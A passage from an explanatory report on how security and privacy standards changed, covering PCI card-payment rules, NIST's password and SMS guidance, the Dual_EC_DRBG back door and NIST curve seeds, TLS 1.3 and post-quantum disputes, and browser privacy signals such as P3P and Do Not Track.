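PCI SSC then made the condition easier to satisfy by publishing an explanation, *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants*. Merchants can either use techniques such as those in the removed requirements or get confirmation from their payment processor that its embedded form, when installed as instructed, protects against script attacks. The condition does not apply to merchants that send shoppers to the processor's own page.

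A merchant that relies on its processor's confirmation has less to do than under the removed requirements, so the change weakens the rules for that merchant. Shoppers may be no worse off, because a processor can build protection once for thousands of shops, many of which would have struggled to monitor scripts themselves. But the council offered no evidence in its announcement on how well processors' protection works, and a merchant's declaration on the form is hard for an outsider to check.

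The shorter questionnaires also affected larger merchants that underwent a full assessment instead. These merchants and their assessors relied on a council answer, FAQ 1331, to argue that requirements missing from a questionnaire did not apply to them either. The council rewrote the answer in August 2026. According to GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria*, merchants could previously settle the matter with their assessor but now need the agreement of their acquirer or card brand. PCI SSC's *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* (2026) presents the change as a clarification prompted by possible misinterpretation. For merchants that had used the argument, the rule is now stricter, and the decision no longer rests with an assessor they pay.

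### What organisations did in practice

Verizon has the longest run of figures on compliance. They come from interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before an organisation's formal annual assessment. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures measure how many kept their controls working between assessments.

| Year | Version assessed | Organisations meeting every requirement | Average share of controls not in place |
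|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.0 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 3.1 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 3.1/3.2 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 3.2 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 3.2/3.2.1 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 3.2.1 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 3.2.1 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 3.2.1 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 3.2.1 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Security Magazine's *Is Payment Card Security Slipping?* (2018) reported that full compliance fell in 2017 after six years of improvement. By 2023 it was far below its 2016 peak, yet the average organisation was missing a smaller share of its controls than in 2015. An organisation loses full compliance if it fails a single control, so these figures show only that fewer organisations had every control in place at once, not that card security collapsed.

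Verizon blames part of the 2023 fall on the work of preparing for version 4.0. That may be right, but it cannot explain the drop between 2016 and 2019, which came before version 4.0 and the pandemic. Stricter wording does not obviously explain the low 2019 figure either, because version 3.2.1 made only minor changes.

The sample is also small. Six assessment firms, including Verizon, supplied the latest data, and Verizon does not claim that the data represent all assessments. It considers the 2021 results unreliable because so few reports came in during the pandemic. The published percentages fit about 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023, which would mean 11 met every requirement in 2022 and 9 in 2023. A change in who took part could explain much of the fall in the share that met every requirement.

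In 2023, 90.5% of the organisations fully met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit, the highest share for any of the 12 requirements. This is consistent with the SSL ban having largely worked among organisations of this kind. Only 47.6% fully met the requirement to test their security regularly, which had the lowest share every year from 2014 to 2023.

Verizon has also linked poor compliance to breaches. Only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card data breach were meeting the requirement to log and monitor access at the time, according to eWeek's account of Verizon's 2018 report. The figure suggests a link, but these organisations are hard to compare with those assessed at an interim check, because investigators who arrive after a theft are looking for failures and organisations facing a check have had time to prepare.

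None of these figures cover merchants that assess themselves. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) examined online shops from the outside. The researchers built a test shop into which they could insert 35 known weaknesses and submitted it to six scanning services. None fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and some certified the shop while it still had major weaknesses. The researchers then ran a lightweight scanner of their own on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have made them non-compliant. Many shops were therefore breaking rules that had been in the standard for years. Because the study is a single snapshot, taken before the script rules existed, it cannot show whether small merchants' security was improving or getting worse.

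## Password and text-message rules in US identity guidelines

NIST Special Publication 800-63 tells US federal agencies how to check that people logging in to their systems are who they claim to be. NIST improved the standard by dropping its earlier advice on passwords. For years, organisations made people mix capitals, digits and symbols in their passwords and change them regularly. NIST at first encouraged both practices, then discouraged them in 2017 and banned them in 2025. In the 2017 revision, NIST also backed away from a plan to stop allowing login codes sent by text message.

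The guidelines bind only federal agencies. In *Comments of CTIA*, written on behalf of the US wireless industry's trade association, Sawanobori, Marinho and Tiano (2020) pointed out that the guidelines have wider influence because other NIST publications that shape government contracts refer to them.

### How NIST estimated password strength

NIST first published its *Electronic Authentication Guideline* in June 2004, with an eight-page appendix on passwords by Bill Burr, a manager there. The 2006 edition lists no corrections to that appendix. Burr measured password strength in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities a guesser faces. A password of *l* characters picked at random from an alphabet of *b* characters has log₂(*b*ˡ) bits of entropy, so eight random characters from a 94-character keyboard have about 52 bits.

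People do not pick at random, so Burr needed an estimate for the passwords they choose themselves. He started from experiments by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. The appendix gave a password:

- 4 bits for its first character
- 2 bits for each of the next seven
- 1.5 bits for each of the 9th to 20th, and 1 bit for each one after that
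- 6 bits if the system demanded both capitals and non-letters
- up to 6 bits if the system rejected words found in a large dictionary

The guidelines had four security levels, and a password was enough on its own only at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 2, an attacker targeting one account could have at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of guessing the password during its life. The number of wrong guesses a system could allow was therefore the estimated number of possible passwords divided by 16,384.

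| Eight-character password | Estimated entropy | Wrong guesses allowed over its life |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely | 18 bits | 16 |
| Checked against a dictionary | 24 bits | 1,024 |
| Checked, with mixed characters required | 30 bits | 65,536 |
| Generated at random | 52.7 bits | About 450 billion |

The bonus for mixed characters let a system tolerate 64 times as many wrong guesses. Regular password changes also helped, because the limit on guesses covered a password's whole life. In one of NIST's examples, a system locked an account for a day after six failures and made users change passwords every two years, so an attacker got only 4,380 guesses at each password.

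NIST admitted that it had little data on the passwords people actually chose, because system administrators were reluctant to share it. It called its method of estimating password strength "a very rough rule of thumb". The method added six bits to the estimate when a system had composition rules (rules on which kinds of character a password must contain), even though NIST expected people to meet those rules in the most predictable way, with a capital at the start and a symbol at the end.

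The appendix allowed a system to accept any password that scored enough bits, including a long phrase without mixed characters. But many organisations treated its advice as a set of rules. MacDailyNews' *The man who wrote those password rules has a new tip* (2017) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that called the appendix the "go-to guide" for federal agencies, universities and large companies.

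Burr told the Journal in 2017 that "much of what I did I now regret". He said the advice "just drives people bananas" and that they choose bad passwords whatever the rules. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, repeats his remarks and wrongly adds that the appendix recommended a change every 90 days. The appendix's two examples have users changing passwords every two years and every ten years. A Defense Department password guideline had already covered regular changes in 1985.

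### What researchers found when they tested the rules

The usual argument for regular password changes is that they lock out an attacker who has already learned a password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, were the first to test this on a large scale. Their university made staff and students change passwords every three months. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol, and nobody could reuse one within a year.

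The university gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the order each user had chosen them. The researchers recovered 31,075 of the passwords using standard guessing tools and a program of their own. For the 7,752 accounts where they had recovered at least one password that the user later replaced, they tried to work out a later password from an earlier one.

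The researchers' program applied the kind of small changes people make to passwords, such as turning a 1 into a 2, doubling an exclamation mark or moving the digits to the front. They trained it on four-fifths of the accounts to determine which changes to try first, then tested it on the rest. They repeated this until every account had been in the test group.

The program found the later password for 41% of accounts by trying up to three changes from a list of 534, taking under three seconds per account on average. That speed assumes the attacker can make unlimited guesses, for instance against a stolen file. Websites usually lock an account after a few failures, but a single change from a list of 50 worked for 17% of accounts, after about four guesses on average. Users who had made small changes before tended to do so again, and the program succeeded 63% of the time among them.

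The researchers also scored the passwords by NIST's method. Accounts in the fifth with the weakest passwords were cracked most often, at 54%, and those in the next fifth least often, at 22%. But accounts in the three strongest fifths were cracked between 40% and 44% of the time. This may be because people who had put effort into a good password did not want to do it again three months later.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the researchers left out accounts whose passwords they could not recover at all. Even if the program had failed on all of those, it would have succeeded on about 31% of the full set. The study also had no comparison group whose passwords never expired, so it could not show whether expiry made people choose weaker passwords. Changing passwords did stop this attack on most accounts. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the benefit was too small to justify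 the annoyance, and suggested dropping expiry, perhaps in exchange for much longer passwords.

Requiring mixed characters did not work much better. The researchers had recovered about 60% of the university's passwords, some with the help of another password from the same account, even though every password contained a letter, a digit and a symbol. Other researchers found that people who had to include three digits often just added "123" to a weak password, which guessing programs can easily guess. In 2012, a team ran several such programs against passwords that people had created under different composition policies. A policy that required only length did very well compared with the others.

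### What NIST removed and what it put in place

NIST published two more versions of the guideline after the 2010 experiment, in December 2011 and August 2013, before it rewrote the password rules in June 2017. Under the 2017 text, operators of login systems "SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)", but "SHALL" force a change if there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. NIST also used "SHOULD NOT" for composition rules, so an agency with a good reason could keep those rules or periodic changes.

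NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and that they often just alter the old password, for instance by increasing a number. Zhang and colleagues had measured this second habit. According to the security blog Bentham's Gaze, NIST's new text largely followed British government guidance from 2015.

Revision 4, published in 2025, turned the advice into a ban. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, login systems "SHALL NOT" impose composition rules or require periodic changes. The same text contains several demands that do the work the old rules were supposed to do:

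- Passwords that people use on their own "SHALL" have at least 15 characters, and those they use with a second factor at least eight.
- Systems "SHALL" reject passwords on a list of common, expected or compromised ones, and tell the user why.
- They "SHALL" limit consecutive failed attempts to 100 at most.
- They "SHALL" allow password managers, programs that create and remember passwords.

The rule on password length became stricter during the revision. Schneier's *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules* quotes the second draft, which required at least eight characters and only recommended ("SHOULD") at least 15.

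NIST explained its ban on composition rules in an appendix, *Strength of Passwords*. Stolen password databases had provided the data on real passwords that the agency could not get in 2004. Analyses of these databases showed that the rules helped less than people first thought, while the burden on users was severe. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" when a system requires a capital, a number and a symbol.

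The evidence made this removal much easier to defend than most. Researchers had published their methods and numbers, so anyone who wanted to keep the old rules could check or challenge them. NIST also spent a year posting drafts of the 2017 text on GitHub, a website where people can comment and propose changes, and counted more than 1,400 comments. The replacement rules probably matter most. If NIST had deleted the composition rules and added nothing, a system could have accepted "password" as a password. The list of banned passwords blocks that, as well as "Password1!", which the old rules would have allowed.

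The experiments show that the old rules gave little protection and that longer passwords give more, which is good reason to expect an improvement. But none of this evidence compares break-ins before and after the change, and nobody appears to have measured how many the change prevented.

Other standards were slower to drop regular password changes. In 2018 researchers still described the practice as widespread, especially at universities and in government, and PCI DSS, the security standard for card payments, still had a rule on it when version 4.0 came out in 2022. An organisation that must meet several standards has to keep a practice until all of them drop it, so a company that took card payments could not rely on NIST's decision alone.

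### The retreat on text-message codes

Many websites text a short code to a user's phone and ask for it after the password, as a second factor. In May 2016, NIST opened for comment a draft of its 2017 revision that "deprecated" these codes. NIST expected to remove them in a future revision, but it banned emailed codes immediately.

In *NIST is No Longer Recommending Two-Factor Authentication Using SMS*, Schneier (2016) quoted a line from the draft under which text codes "will no longer be allowed" in future releases. A post on the software company SAP's blog has nearly the same sentence with "may" in place of "will", which makes the removal only a possibility. Both quotations could be accurate, because NIST was editing the draft continually that summer.

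News coverage was heavy, and some headlines announced the end of text codes. Paul Grassi, a senior standards adviser at NIST, replied in a post on 29 July, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *NIST recommends against SMS as second authentication factor* (2016). The post gave two reasons for the proposal. A phone number may belong to an internet calling account protected only by a password, so the user has two passwords and no second factor. Attackers were also getting better at intercepting or redirecting text messages in bulk, without touching anyone's phone. NIST accepted that a text code was still better than a password alone. It also asked people who disagreed to say so.

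Many commenters objected to NIST's recommendation against using text messages as a second factor. Telesign, which sells account verification, called it a step in the wrong direction. A member of the public who later read the comments told NIST that many came from companies. They worried that switching would be hard, and that people were already reluctant to use any second factor, let alone one that took more setting up than a phone number.

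Mondaq's *Moving on to new digital identity authentication guidelines* reports that NIST's final text of June 2017 classified text-message codes as "restricted" instead of deprecating them. Agencies could keep using them under conditions. To address the problem of internet calling accounts, NIST kept the requirement that systems verify that the phone number belonged to a specific physical device.

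The SAP blogger credited "considerably lobbying" [sic] by numerous organisations, including CTIA, and concluded that "something must have worked". SAP was in the messaging business and welcomed the result, so this is an interested party's guess about the cause. CTIA's detailed comments don't show what it had asked for in 2016, because they date from August 2020, three years after the decision, when NIST asked whether text codes should remain restricted in revision 4. The record shows only that NIST invited objections, companies objected that switching would be hard, and NIST changed course.

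In 2020 Sawanobori and colleagues asked NIST to encourage text-message codes "as appropriate". They argued that the codes are convenient and nearly universal, that people avoid or work around anything more burdensome, and that NIST should not favour one technology over another. The point about convenience has some merit, because a strong method doesn't protect people who refuse to use it. But one source they cited for it was a blog post from OpenMarket, a messaging company. They did not dispute that attackers could intercept the messages.

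Revision 4 kept the restriction, and codes sent by text or voice call over the telephone network are now the only restricted method. NIST's stated reason is that such methods remain necessary for some government services for the public. An agency that accepts these codes has to offer at least one unrestricted alternative, warn users about the risks, cover any additional risks in its risk assessment, and write a plan for moving away from the codes in case NIST stops allowing them.

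The "restricted" label is weaker than the 2016 draft's rule but stricter than the treatment of ordinary login methods, because it gave agencies extra duties. NIST has rejected other methods entirely. Revision 4 still bans email codes, and it no longer accepts login requests that a user can approve with a tap after comparing two codes, because attackers had sent people so many requests that some approved one just to make them stop.

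NIST had evidence against both the password rules and text-message codes, but the codes were much harder to drop. Removing the password rules saved users trouble and spared agencies the work of enforcing them. To replace text codes, agencies would have had to buy and support another method and persuade millions of people to set it up. Federal agencies can still use text codes nine years after NIST first said it expected to remove them.

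## Encryption standards: a suspect random number generator and TLS 1.3

NIST changed its plan for text-message codes in response to objections it had invited. Ten years earlier, it had published an encryption standard, Special Publication 800-90, despite objections to part of it. The standard described four ways for a computer to generate random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting the US government's own.

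Computers make secret keys from random numbers. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages without breaking the encryption itself.

### How two constants could hide a back door

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding P to itself *s* times gives another point, written *s*P. This is easy to compute, but nobody has a practical way to go back from *s*P to *s* on an ordinary computer. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it:

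- outputs the horizontal coordinate of *s*Q, minus 16 of its 256 bits
- replaces *s* with the horizontal coordinate of *s*P

Suppose the person who chose the points first picked a number *d* and set P = *d*Q. After seeing one output, that person can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits to get a list of candidates for *s*Q. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, and the horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next secret. The person can use the next output to check which candidate was right, and can then compute everything the generator will produce.

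Outsiders cannot find *d* from P and Q, so they cannot tell whether anyone has it. The designers could have removed this doubt by putting a public phrase through a scrambling function to produce Q, because then nobody would have known *d*.

### From a banking committee to a federal standard

The work began around 1998 in a committee of X9, a US standards body for banking. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalls that X9's documents were not available to the public, which made it hard to get comments from academics, and that NIST and NSA staff did most of the writing. Kelsey joined the project for NIST in 2003. A year later he asked Don Johnson, an engineer working on the draft, where Q had come from. In an email that is now public, Johnson answered that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q openly and that he was not allowed to discuss it in public.

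Other bodies adopted the algorithm before NIST did. According to Niederhagen's timeline in *Dual EC*, a draft of the banking standard included it in June 2004, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products that year. An international standard included it in 2005, and NIST released its own draft that December. Early in 2006, researchers showed that the algorithm's output was measurably less random than it should be. NIST published the standard that June without fixing this. Companies could generate their own points, but had to use the published ones in products that needed federal certification.

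Under the first version of the standard, the back door was hard to use against software that mixed extra input into the generator before each block of output. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains that NIST's March 2007 revision added a step that removed this obstacle. Some later analysts did not realise that the first version lacked this step. The step would help an attacker, but that alone does not show who asked for it or why.

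That August, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed a cryptography conference how someone who knew *d* could predict the output. They did not accuse anyone of knowing it. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, told readers not to use the algorithm "under any circumstances". He also found it odd that NIST had included something so slow when the same standard offered better choices, but NIST kept the algorithm in the standard for another six years.

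In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to influence encryption standards. NIST then "strongly" advised against using the algorithm and reopened the standard for comment (Route Fifty, *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door*, 2013). In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the algorithm RSA's default. RSA denied knowingly adopting a back door. NIST removed the algorithm from its draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015.

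The case against the NSA is strong by the test for who pushed a change. The agency supplied the algorithm and, by Johnson's account, blocked the safer way of choosing Q before any standards body had approved the algorithm. Nobody outside the NSA has produced *d*, so the claim that the agency kept it rests on the leaked documents and on how well the design would work as a backdoor.

It is unknown how many messages anyone read this way. Researchers who tested real products found many complications that the simple attack described above leaves out. Project Bullrun reports that the attack's difficulty varied between RSA's, Microsoft's and OpenSSL's software, partly because of bugs. A proposed addition to TLS called Extended Random would have made the attack easier by exposing more of the generator's output. An NSA employee co-wrote that proposal for the IETF, which never made it a standard.

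The clearest case of harm involved a different attacker. The network equipment maker Juniper used the algorithm with its own Q, and in 2012 an intruder replaced that Q in Juniper's code. Juniper found the change three years later.

### What NIST changed afterwards

In 2014 the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which advises NIST, and a panel of outside experts reviewed how the agency makes encryption standards. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, they concluded that NIST ignored the concerns raised in 2006 because it lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much. Kelsey (2014), in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, agreed that there had been "many reasons" to reject or modify the algorithm.

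The committee told NIST to bring in more outside experts. It also wanted the requirement to work with the NSA reviewed, and changed wherever it hindered NIST's independence. In its October response to the committee, NIST reported that it had begun an internal review of its existing encryption publications, reorganised how it tracks changes to drafts and taken part in the IETF's research group on cryptography (NIST (2014)). After two rounds of public comment, NIST completed its current procedures, which include public answers to comments, in March 2016.

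Under those rules, NIST could still have published Dual_EC_DRBG over the researchers' objections, because it alone decides the text. But it would have had to respond to them in public, and a question about the origin of Q would have been awkward to answer. The rules also have a gap, because NIST can withhold national security material, which might well include an answer from the NSA.

Other countries had good reason to stop relying on NIST after 2013, but *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) found that no credible alternative had emerged.

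### The curve seeds that turned out to be innocent

The NSA had also supplied numbers, without saying where they came from, for an earlier NIST standard, a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures published in 2000. The designers had put one of these numbers, called a "seed", through a scrambling function for each curve and used the result to set the curve's shape. Some readers suspected that the NSA might have tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording.

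Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) settled the question in October by showing that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. For P-256, the best known of the curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the generator's 1,842nd seed is the one in the standard.

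This leaves little room for a back door. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how someone could plant a hypothetical weakness by choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculates that a person who could pick any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it, would have had barely 2³⁰ choices, about a trillionth of the number needed. He cannot explain why the designers skipped roughly half of the valid seeds, but his estimate allows for such skips.

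Before October 2026, the curve seeds and the point Q looked much alike because both were unexplained constants from the same agency. The explanation for the seeds was missing because of a lost record and a faulty memory. The evidence that set Q apart was a specific way to exploit it and an email saying that the NSA had turned down the open alternative. The lack of an explanation for a constant is a good reason to ask for a different one, but it is little evidence of why someone chose it.

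### Why TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key exchange

Before a browser and a website can exchange private data, they need a shared key. TLS versions up to 1.2 let them set one up with RSA key exchange, in which the browser generates a secret and encrypts it with the website's public key, and the website decrypts it with its private key. The website uses the same private key for every visitor, often for years. Someone who records the traffic now and obtains the private key later can decrypt all of it.

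The alternative, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, avoids this. Each side picks a new secret number for the connection and sends the other a value computed from it. Each can work out the shared key from its own number and the other's value, while an eavesdropper who sees only the two values cannot. Both sides then delete their numbers. The website uses its long-term key only to prove its identity, so someone who steals that key later cannot decrypt old connections with it. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

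The IETF's TLS working group agreed in spring 2014 to leave RSA key exchange out of version 1.3. This removal made the standard stricter.

Dropping RSA key exchange also took away a monitoring method that banks relied on. Many large companies encrypt traffic inside their own data centres, copy it to monitoring equipment and decrypt it there with the servers' RSA keys. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology arm of a US bank trade group, asked the working group to keep RSA key exchange. He wrote that banks used decryption to find malware and fraud, and that the law required them to keep readable records of what some employees, such as brokers, said to clients. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied, "My view concerning your request: no." He added that the group had dropped RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier.

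The operators had a real problem. They owned the servers and the network, and replacing the monitoring equipment would be expensive. They could have stayed on TLS 1.2, but the payment card industry had just banned older versions and might later ban TLS 1.2 too.

In July 2017, supporters of data-centre monitoring returned to the IETF with a design. A server would reuse one Diffie–Hellman number for many connections and give a copy to the monitoring equipment, which could then work out the key for each connection. Opponents replied that nothing would confine the method to data centres, and that a government could make a public website use it without visitors noticing. The IETF had also had a policy since 2000 of not designing its protocols for wiretapping. The meeting in Prague was split over the design. A second version, which required the browser to agree to be monitored, failed to win consensus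 in London in March 2018. Russ Housley, a former chair of the IETF, had co-written both versions.

### The variant at ETSI

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. That autumn the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members are mostly companies and government bodies that pay to belong, published a variant with the reused number and called it Enterprise TLS. The IETF objected that people would take it for a version of TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security in 2019.

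Ordinary browsers can connect to a server that uses the variant, because it looks like normal TLS 1.3 from outside. ETSI required the server's certificate to carry a notice, but browsers do not look for one. The IETF's refusal therefore kept the practice out of its own standard but could not stop a company from reusing the number. After ETSI published the variant, a company could tell an auditor or a customer that it followed a European standard, even though the working group with the most expertise in TLS had rejected the method.

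Moving a proposal to another body is not always a way around objections. ETSI wrote its variant for company networks, and NIST later tested a similar approach in which servers replace the shared number regularly. But NIST also tested software that passes each connection's key to the monitoring equipment without any change to TLS, so operators had another way to inspect traffic, though it meant more work.

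The bodies differed in how much an opponent could do.

| Body | Who could take part | What was public | What an objector could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| X9, until about 2005 | Committee members | Not the working drafts | Members could argue and vote |
| NIST in 2006 | Anyone could comment on the draft | The draft, but not the dealings with the NSA | Send comments, which NIST could ignore |
| NIST since 2016 | Anyone can comment | Comments and responses, with exceptions | Get a public answer, but NIST decides |
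| IETF | Anyone, free of charge | Drafts, emails and minutes | Hold up consensus with an unanswered technical objection, then appeal |
| ETSI | Mainly paying members | The finished standard | Members can vote, while outsiders can write in |

The IETF gave opponents of the banks' request the most power, and the request failed. This is only one case, and the banks also arrived late and asked for something most cryptographers disliked. The next dispute in the same working group was harder because the experts were divided.

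### The dispute over post-quantum encryption, 2025 and 2026

Large quantum computers, if built, will break the Diffie–Hellman exchange in TLS 1.3. In August 2024 NIST standardised a replacement, ML-KEM, based on mathematical structures called lattices. In June 2026 the IETF approved a "hybrid" that runs ML-KEM alongside the older method, so an attacker has to break both. The dispute is about a second document, which describes how to use ML-KEM alone.

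Supporters want a stable reference for people who have already decided to use ML-KEM alone. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, stresses that the document would be informational and that the official registry would not mark the option as recommended. Three outside standards groups, including the one that writes mobile phone standards, told the IETF that they supported publication or needed stable references. Some government purchasing rules, including the NSA's, prescribe ML-KEM alone.

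Bernstein, who leads the opposition, argued in a message to the working group that dropping the older method creates a security risk for negligible savings. Lange objected that readers will treat any IETF document as an endorsement, regardless of the registry entry.

The working group's chairs first declared rough consensus to adopt the document in April 2025. One chair, an author of the draft, stood aside. Bernstein challenged the decision, and in August took it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents (Bernstein (2025), in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*). The IESG eventually asked the area director overseeing the group, whose handling of the matter Bernstein had appealed, to check the chairs' decision. The area director agreed with the chairs.

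The chairs then asked three times whether the text was ready. After the first round, in late 2025, they found no consensus to publish it as it stood. By Bernstein's count, 22 people objected in February 2026. In July, after the third round, the chairs declared rough consensus and put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, a European Commission official who had objected in February, asked how they had reached that figure. The chairs declined to release further analysis, according to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026).

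Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, thinks the decision to publish was defensible but objects to counting supporters. That seems right, because the share of supporters settles little under the IETF's own idea of rough consensus, and Lange wrote that nobody had addressed any of her objections. Outsiders can read the emails and judge the arguments, which they couldn't do with X9's drafts, but they can't see how the chairs weighed those arguments.

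Objectors did change the text. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM lets one side of a connection see raw output from the other side's random number generator, which is what an attacker needs to exploit Dual_EC_DRBG. The scheme NIST based ML-KEM on had scrambled that output first. NIST removed the step, reasoning that its standard already required an approved generator, but Dual_EC_DRBG had once been approved too. The draft now warns about randomness and cites research on the Dual_EC_DRBG back door. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited final comments until 13 August. Melnikov (2026), in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*, raised no security concerns, given that the document was informational and the option not recommended.

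In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM itself than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. The group expects the attack to improve, and encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the NSA was responding to separate discoveries, and that nobody had publicly broken any encryption in use as of 5 December.

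The attack supports the objectors less than it may appear to, because it needs a large quantum computer, which would also break the older method in the TLS hybrid. The hybrid protects people if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with ordinary computers. Protection against a better quantum attack would require a second post-quantum scheme built on different mathematics, which neither TLS document provides.

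## Browser privacy signals: P3P, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

The encryption disputes were about what a standard should say, but with online privacy the harder part was getting websites to follow the standard once it existed. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has worked on three ways for browsers to act on their users' privacy preferences. Many websites published meaningless or false P3P statements, and most ignored Do Not Track. Global Privacy Control closely resembles Do Not Track, but California and several other states require businesses to obey it.

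P3P, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control all deal with tracking. A web page usually loads material from other companies, such as advertisements, and those companies can store small files called cookies in the visitor's browser. An advertising company with ads on thousands of sites can use its cookies to follow one person across all of them.

| | P3P | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|---|
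| Period | Published in 2002 | 2011 to 2019 | Since 2020 |
| Sender | The website | The browser | The browser |
| Message | Codes describing how the site uses data | "DNT: 1" | "Sec-GPC: 1" |
| What the site should do | Describe its practices truthfully | Limit tracking across sites | Not sell or share the user's data |
| Risk in ignoring it | Action for deception, in theory | None, unless the site had promised to comply | Fines in California and some other states |

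### P3P and its meaningless policies

Under P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a website published its privacy policy in a form that software could read, and the browser compared the policy with the user's settings. A site could also send a "compact policy" with each cookie. This was a string of short codes, such as TEL for telemarketing or NID for no identifying data. The standard required sites to write these codes in good faith and to publish a corresponding full policy.

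Many sites adopted compact policies because of Microsoft's Internet Explorer. By default, versions 6 to 8 rejected a third party's cookie if it had no compact policy, or if the policy stated that the third party collected identifying data without giving users a choice. But the browser checked only for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. It ignored invalid codes and did not check that the required ones were present, so it would accept a cookie whose policy was a meaningless string.

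*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) measured how often this happened. In August 2010 the Carnegie Mellon researchers collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used a program to check them for invalid, missing and contradictory codes. It found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34%. The share was 24% when counted by domain, because a few hosting companies repeated the same errors across many sites. Internet Explorer's default settings would have accepted about 98% of the faulty policies.

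Some errors were typing mistakes, but others look deliberate. Amazon's whole policy was the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK". Microsoft's own support site recommended an invalid policy to work around a problem with page frames, and the researchers found that policy 2,756 times.

The 34% error rate understates the problem, because a valid policy could still be false. A blog post had recommended a string of valid codes that would get cookies past any privacy setting, and 4,360 sites in the sample used it. The researchers checked 30 of those sites by hand. Half had no human-readable privacy policy, and none of the other policies matched the codes. The sample came largely from an old web crawl and one search engine's records, so the error rate may not hold for the web as a whole.

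The sites sent the compact policies that the browser checked for, but those policies bore little relation to what the sites did with people's data. TRUSTe, an outside privacy certifier, did not catch this either. Of 391 sites that had both a compact policy and a TRUSTe seal, 134 had errors in the policy.

P3P had some legal backing. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was a binding statement to consumers. The US Federal Trade Commission could probably have acted against false policies as deceptive, but Leon and colleagues noted that it had never done so. Microsoft dropped P3P in Windows 10.

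### What Do Not Track asked of websites

Do Not Track reversed P3P's direction by having the browser send a signal to the site. The browser sent "DNT: 1" with every request for a page or an image, and the site was supposed to act on it. According to LWN, Microsoft and Apple added the setting to their browsers in early 2011, and Google added it in November 2012. W3C formed a working group in September 2011 to write the standard.

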